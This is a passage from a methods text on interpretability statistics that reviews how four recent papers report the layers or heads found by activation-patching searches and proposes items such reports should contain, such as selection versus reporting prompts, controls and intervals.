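The edit works well on familiar menus. The gain is 65.6 percentage points (99% interval 57.0 to 74.2), and it is positive in all 32 worlds. A second version of the edit, trained on a different selection of menus, gained 63.3 points (99% interval 53.1 to 72.7). Sun and Kazakov used 99% intervals as a Bonferroni correction for five preregistered comparisons, and they resampled whole worlds instead of individual menus.

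On recombined menus, the gain disappears, and the model often picks the identifier that was previously correct. In one example, training had rewarded an option that cost 24 and needed only permissions that the new profile grants. After recombination, the same identifier cost 41 and needed two permissions that the profile lacks, but the edited model still chose it. The answers to the eligibility questions stayed the same, token for token.

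The counts for recombined menus weren't among the registered comparisons, but the second version of the edit showed the same pattern. Incomplete training doesn't explain it, because right choices on recombined menus fell from 37 to 25 of 88 even among the vectors that had learned all eight training menus. The vectors seem to have made the model favour particular identifiers without making it apply the new profile. A donor control on the familiar menus would not have revealed this, because it tests whether a patch's content matters for one question and doesn't test whether the model can use that content for others.

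Other interventions did affect how the model used the facts. In a secondary test planned in advance, Sun and Kazakov replaced the activations of one profile's permissions with those from a prompt that listed different permissions. At block 15, this changed 50 of 64 eligibility answers in the intended direction when the task used that profile, and disrupted only one of 64 when it didn't. The patch failed its test at block 31, which they had registered as the main site.

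Even at block 15, the model made the right choice in only 18 of 64 cases, compared with 33 when the prompt itself contained the new permissions. This patch also covered at least 51 tokens and used natural activations, whereas the learned edit changed one token near the end of the network. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the depth, the number of tokens or the natural activations made the difference.

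## What a report of a best site should contain

To judge a best site, a reader needs to know which prompts the researcher used to choose it, which prompts they used to measure its effect, what the control was, and how uncertain the result is. Four papers published between October 2025 and October 2026 show how much of this information researchers report.

### How four recent papers report their sites

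*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) looked for the layers that make a model favour the answers people prefer. Chaudhury copied activations from an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one of its 16 layers at a time. The score was the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model arrives at a stated confidence such as "highly likely". In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, they replaced the input vectors of the model's answer to a quiz question with averages, then restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time. Restoring the vector at the line break straight after the answer worked best at layer 25, while restoring it at the last token of the prompt worked well only after layer 30. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as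 the answer ends and retrieves the result when asked for its confidence.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) examined how hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends. For five models and nine kinds of hint, they patched every layer and ranked the layers by how much of the change in next-token probabilities each reproduced. They then measured how far a hint moved the activations in the top ten layers and correlated this with how much the recommendations changed.

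Li and colleagues ran the greedy search described earlier to find heads in Pythia-410M that pass on how often two symbols occur in a prompt.

| Paper | Prompts that chose the site | Prompts behind the reported effect | Control | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 80 pairs of answers | Apparently the same 80; Chaudhury does not mention a split | Random noise; the base model's own activations | None |
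| Kumaran and colleagues | 200 questions answered with high confidence | Apparently the same 200; the method section does not mention a split | The token after the line break | Standard errors for some experiments, but none described for patching |
| Yan and colleagues | 30 of 50 dialogues for each model and hint | All 50, including those 30 | Random directions, when removing a hint's effect | None for correlations; 95% bootstrap for removal |
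| Li and colleagues | 48 prompts per symbol count | 96 in a separate batch, but often identical to the first 48 | 120 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer | Standard deviation over five runs; 95% bootstrap where prompts differ |

#### One set of prompts for both jobs

Chaudhury's controls had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the tuned activations carry something useful. The evidence for any one layer is much weaker. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain on each pair from how much the two models' activations differed at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference there went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the others, so the zeros for layers 7 and 9 don't show that those layers are unimportant.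 Chaudhury then used layer 9 in a follow-up test without explaining the choice.

Kumaran and colleagues' main conclusion depends less on any single peak. They tested 66 sites (22 of the 62 layers at each of three token positions). Their summary shows each position, including the control, at its own best layer, so the control has the same chance to benefit from the search. Other interventions also had their largest effects at the line break and at a similar depth, in layers 21 to 25 when they added a "confident" direction and in layer 26 when they swapped activations between questions. This agreement supports the location, but it doesn't correct the size of the recovery at layer 25.

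The swap experiment also shows why readers need exact prompt counts. Kumaran and colleagues ran 400 low-confidence trials, but they drew them with replacement from only 221 questions. On average, 400 such draws contain about 185 different questions, so a standard error that treated the trials as 400 independent questions would be too small.

Yan and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.87 in their abstract. That is the highest of the 80 correlations they could calculate, across two measures of how far the recommendations moved. An ordinary 95% interval for it, from 50 dialogues, runs from about 0.78 to 0.92 and does not account for choosing the highest. Their full table shows that hints about Black culture gave positive correlations in all five models. They also used the same dialogues to choose the layers, but this probably adds only a little bias, because they ranked layers by their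 effect on the next token and not by the correlation itself. They list this reuse as a concern in their appendix but do not report a test of it.

Yan and colleagues also removed each hint's direction from the activations at several strengths, and their main table shows every result at the strength that worked best. For race in Qwen3-8B, with hints about race and age in the same dialogue, this lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.130, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.140. The share fell by 0.059 at the strength that removes the direction exactly. Much of that difference may be a real effect of the stronger intervention, but the interval does not account for the choice of strength. They also do not say whether the bootstrap resampled dialogues or the 50 underlying scenarios, each of which supplies several dialogues.

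The result at exact removal has a better control. In a separate run, removing the hint's direction lowered the share by 0.060, while a random direction that changed the activations by the same amount raised it by 0.009.

#### Separate batches that contain the same prompt

Li and colleagues come closest to a full report. They used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but in three of their four symbol orders the counts determine the whole prompt, so the second batch repeats the first. They say so and give no prompt-based interval for those orders.

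The tests on other inputs are more informative. At the symbol counts used for selection, switching off the chosen heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order. At new counts, switching off the same heads removed 61.2% to 83.9%, a drop of four to eight percentage points for every order. Selection bias may explain some of the drop, but the heads may also matter less at other counts.

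In a further test, Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbol prompts, then switched them off while the model answered questions about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Selection bias can't explain this 7.4-point difference, because no written report influenced the choice of heads. But Li and colleagues give no interval for the difference, although their own criterion for this test required one.

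For the random symbol order, they also repeated the entire search on 99 datasets with shuffled labels. The real result had a p-value of 0.01, the smallest that 99 repeats can give. Like Tai's permutation test, this test accounts for selection. It shows that the search found a real effect, but not that these heads are the only ones that would work.

### Eight things to report

The table lists what a reader needs and why. The last column gives an invented example of a researcher studying the Mary and John task in a 32-layer model.

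| Item | Why a reader needs it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates searched | The reader has to know what the winner beat. | The attention block's output at the last token, in each of 32 layers |
| Selection rule | "Highest mean" and "first layer above 0.4" can pick different layers. | Highest mean recovery |
| Prompt counts and exclusions | Dropping prompts changes the population that the average describes. | 50 selection prompts, after dropping 4; 50 reporting prompts, after dropping 3; all 7 had a gap below 1 logit, a limit set in advance |
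| Full sweep | The other scores show whether the winner stands out. | Layer 13: 0.41; layer 14: 0.47; layer 15: 0.45; all others below 0.35 and listed in an appendix |
| Selection and reporting estimates, side by side | A large drop warns that the search may have inflated the first score. | Recovery of 0.47 on selection prompts and 0.38 on reporting prompts |
| Paired advantage, with its interval and resampling unit | A difference is hard to interpret without knowing the control, the uncertainty and what counts as one observation. | 0.38 against 0.15 for the same block's output from an unrelated clean prompt; advantage 0.23, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.32; one prompt per template, resampled by template |
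| Number of comparisons | Every extra site or method gives luck another chance. | 32 layers, one corruption and one score; only layer 14 tested on reporting prompts |
| Selection frequency | It shows how easily another sample could have produced a different winner. | In 100 reruns of the sweep, layer 14 won 48, layer 15 won 37, layer 13 won 11 and other layers won 4 |

The drop from 0.47 to 0.38 includes sampling error, so it doesn't measure the selection bias. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.40 in both sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the drop is −0.07 to 0.25, so sampling error alone could explain it. The researcher should still use 0.38 as the estimate, because it comes from prompts the search didn't use.

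These results support the following claim: *On new prompts of this kind, copying in the clean output of layer 14's attention block restores more of the lost logit difference than copying in the same block's output from an unrelated prompt, by 0.23 on average (95% interval 0.14 to 0.32).*

They don't support these two:

- *Layer 14 is the most important layer for this task.* The researcher tested no other layer on the new prompts, and layer 15 was almost as good in the sweep.
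- *The model works out the right name in layer 14.* The attention block may only pass on a signal that earlier layers computed.

### Labelling a sweep when there are no new prompts

Sometimes a researcher has too few suitable prompts to set any aside. The sweep is still worth publishing if its label makes clear that one set of prompts did both jobs. In the invented example, the label could read: *Exploratory result. We chose layer 14 from 32 layers and measured its effect on the same 50 prompts, so the recovery of 0.47 is probably too high.*

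The label should appear next to the number everywhere, including in the abstract. The researcher should also give an interval that accounts for the search across layers. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the ordinary interval runs from 0.36 to 0.58 and the Bonferroni interval for 32 layers from 0.29 to 0.65. Both are centred on the inflated score. The wording should describe the sweep ("layer 14 had the highest recovery") rather than the model ("the model uses layer 14"). If the paper also names the layer, control and score for a future test, another team can run that test without making new choices.

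Kadu and colleagues are unusually strict about this label. In the replication described earlier, their results fell within both preregistered margins, but the comparison with control heads was unresolved. Their registered rule required every criterion to pass, so they call the whole result exploratory. They also report that two other registered hypotheses failed.

### Two published checklists

Asiaee's checklist has four items, all about estimating an average reliably:

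- State the population of prompts, the population of interventions and the score.
- Report a confidence sequence and not just a single estimate.
- Describe any adaptive sampling.
- After scanning many components, either correct the intervals or label them as "post-selection" and optimistic.

Adaptive sampling means testing more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would overrepresent those interventions, so the researcher has to give them less weight. Asiaee draws a fixed share of the tests from the adaptive rule and the rest from the intended mix. If the adaptive share is 30%, no score can have a weight above 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. The checklist includes this share and confirmation that the researcher applied the weights.

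Kadu and colleagues' six items are mainly about which explanations an experiment can tell apart:

- Decide which mechanisms to consider, and how to summarise the activations, before using the scores to adjust either, and record when each decision was made.
- Save the internal states that the patches produce as well as the scores.
- Compare two kinds of patch over the same range of values.
- Test a fitted model on interventions it hasn't seen before trusting its intervals.
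- When claiming that one site's effect stays the same after another site changes, patch both sites and measure the computer's rounding noise.
- Choose heads, prompts or templates as the unit of analysis to suit the design.

The item on matching ranges comes from an easy mistake. Kadu and colleagues' single-site patches went past the donor's value by up to half the distance between the clean value and the donor's, but their first joint patches, which change two sites at once, stopped at the donor's value. With these mismatched ranges, joint patching seemed to give weaker evidence than single-site patching about at least one possible mechanism in 105 of 185 runs. When both used the same range, this happened in only 9 runs.

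The two checklists overlap little. Both cover specifying interventions and accounting for uncertainty, but only Asiaee's has an item on scanning many components, and only Kadu and colleagues' has one on when the researcher made each decision. A researcher who reports a best site should follow both items.

Two of Asiaee's items need qualification. A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval and is necessary only if the researcher checks the results as they come in. Labelling an interval instead of correcting it is a weak option, because the label doesn't tell readers how far off the interval may be.

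Neither checklist includes the full sweep, the excluded prompts, the selection and reporting estimates side by side, or how often the site ranked first. A paper could follow both checklists and readers still couldn't tell whether layer 14 clearly beat layer 15 or came first by chance.
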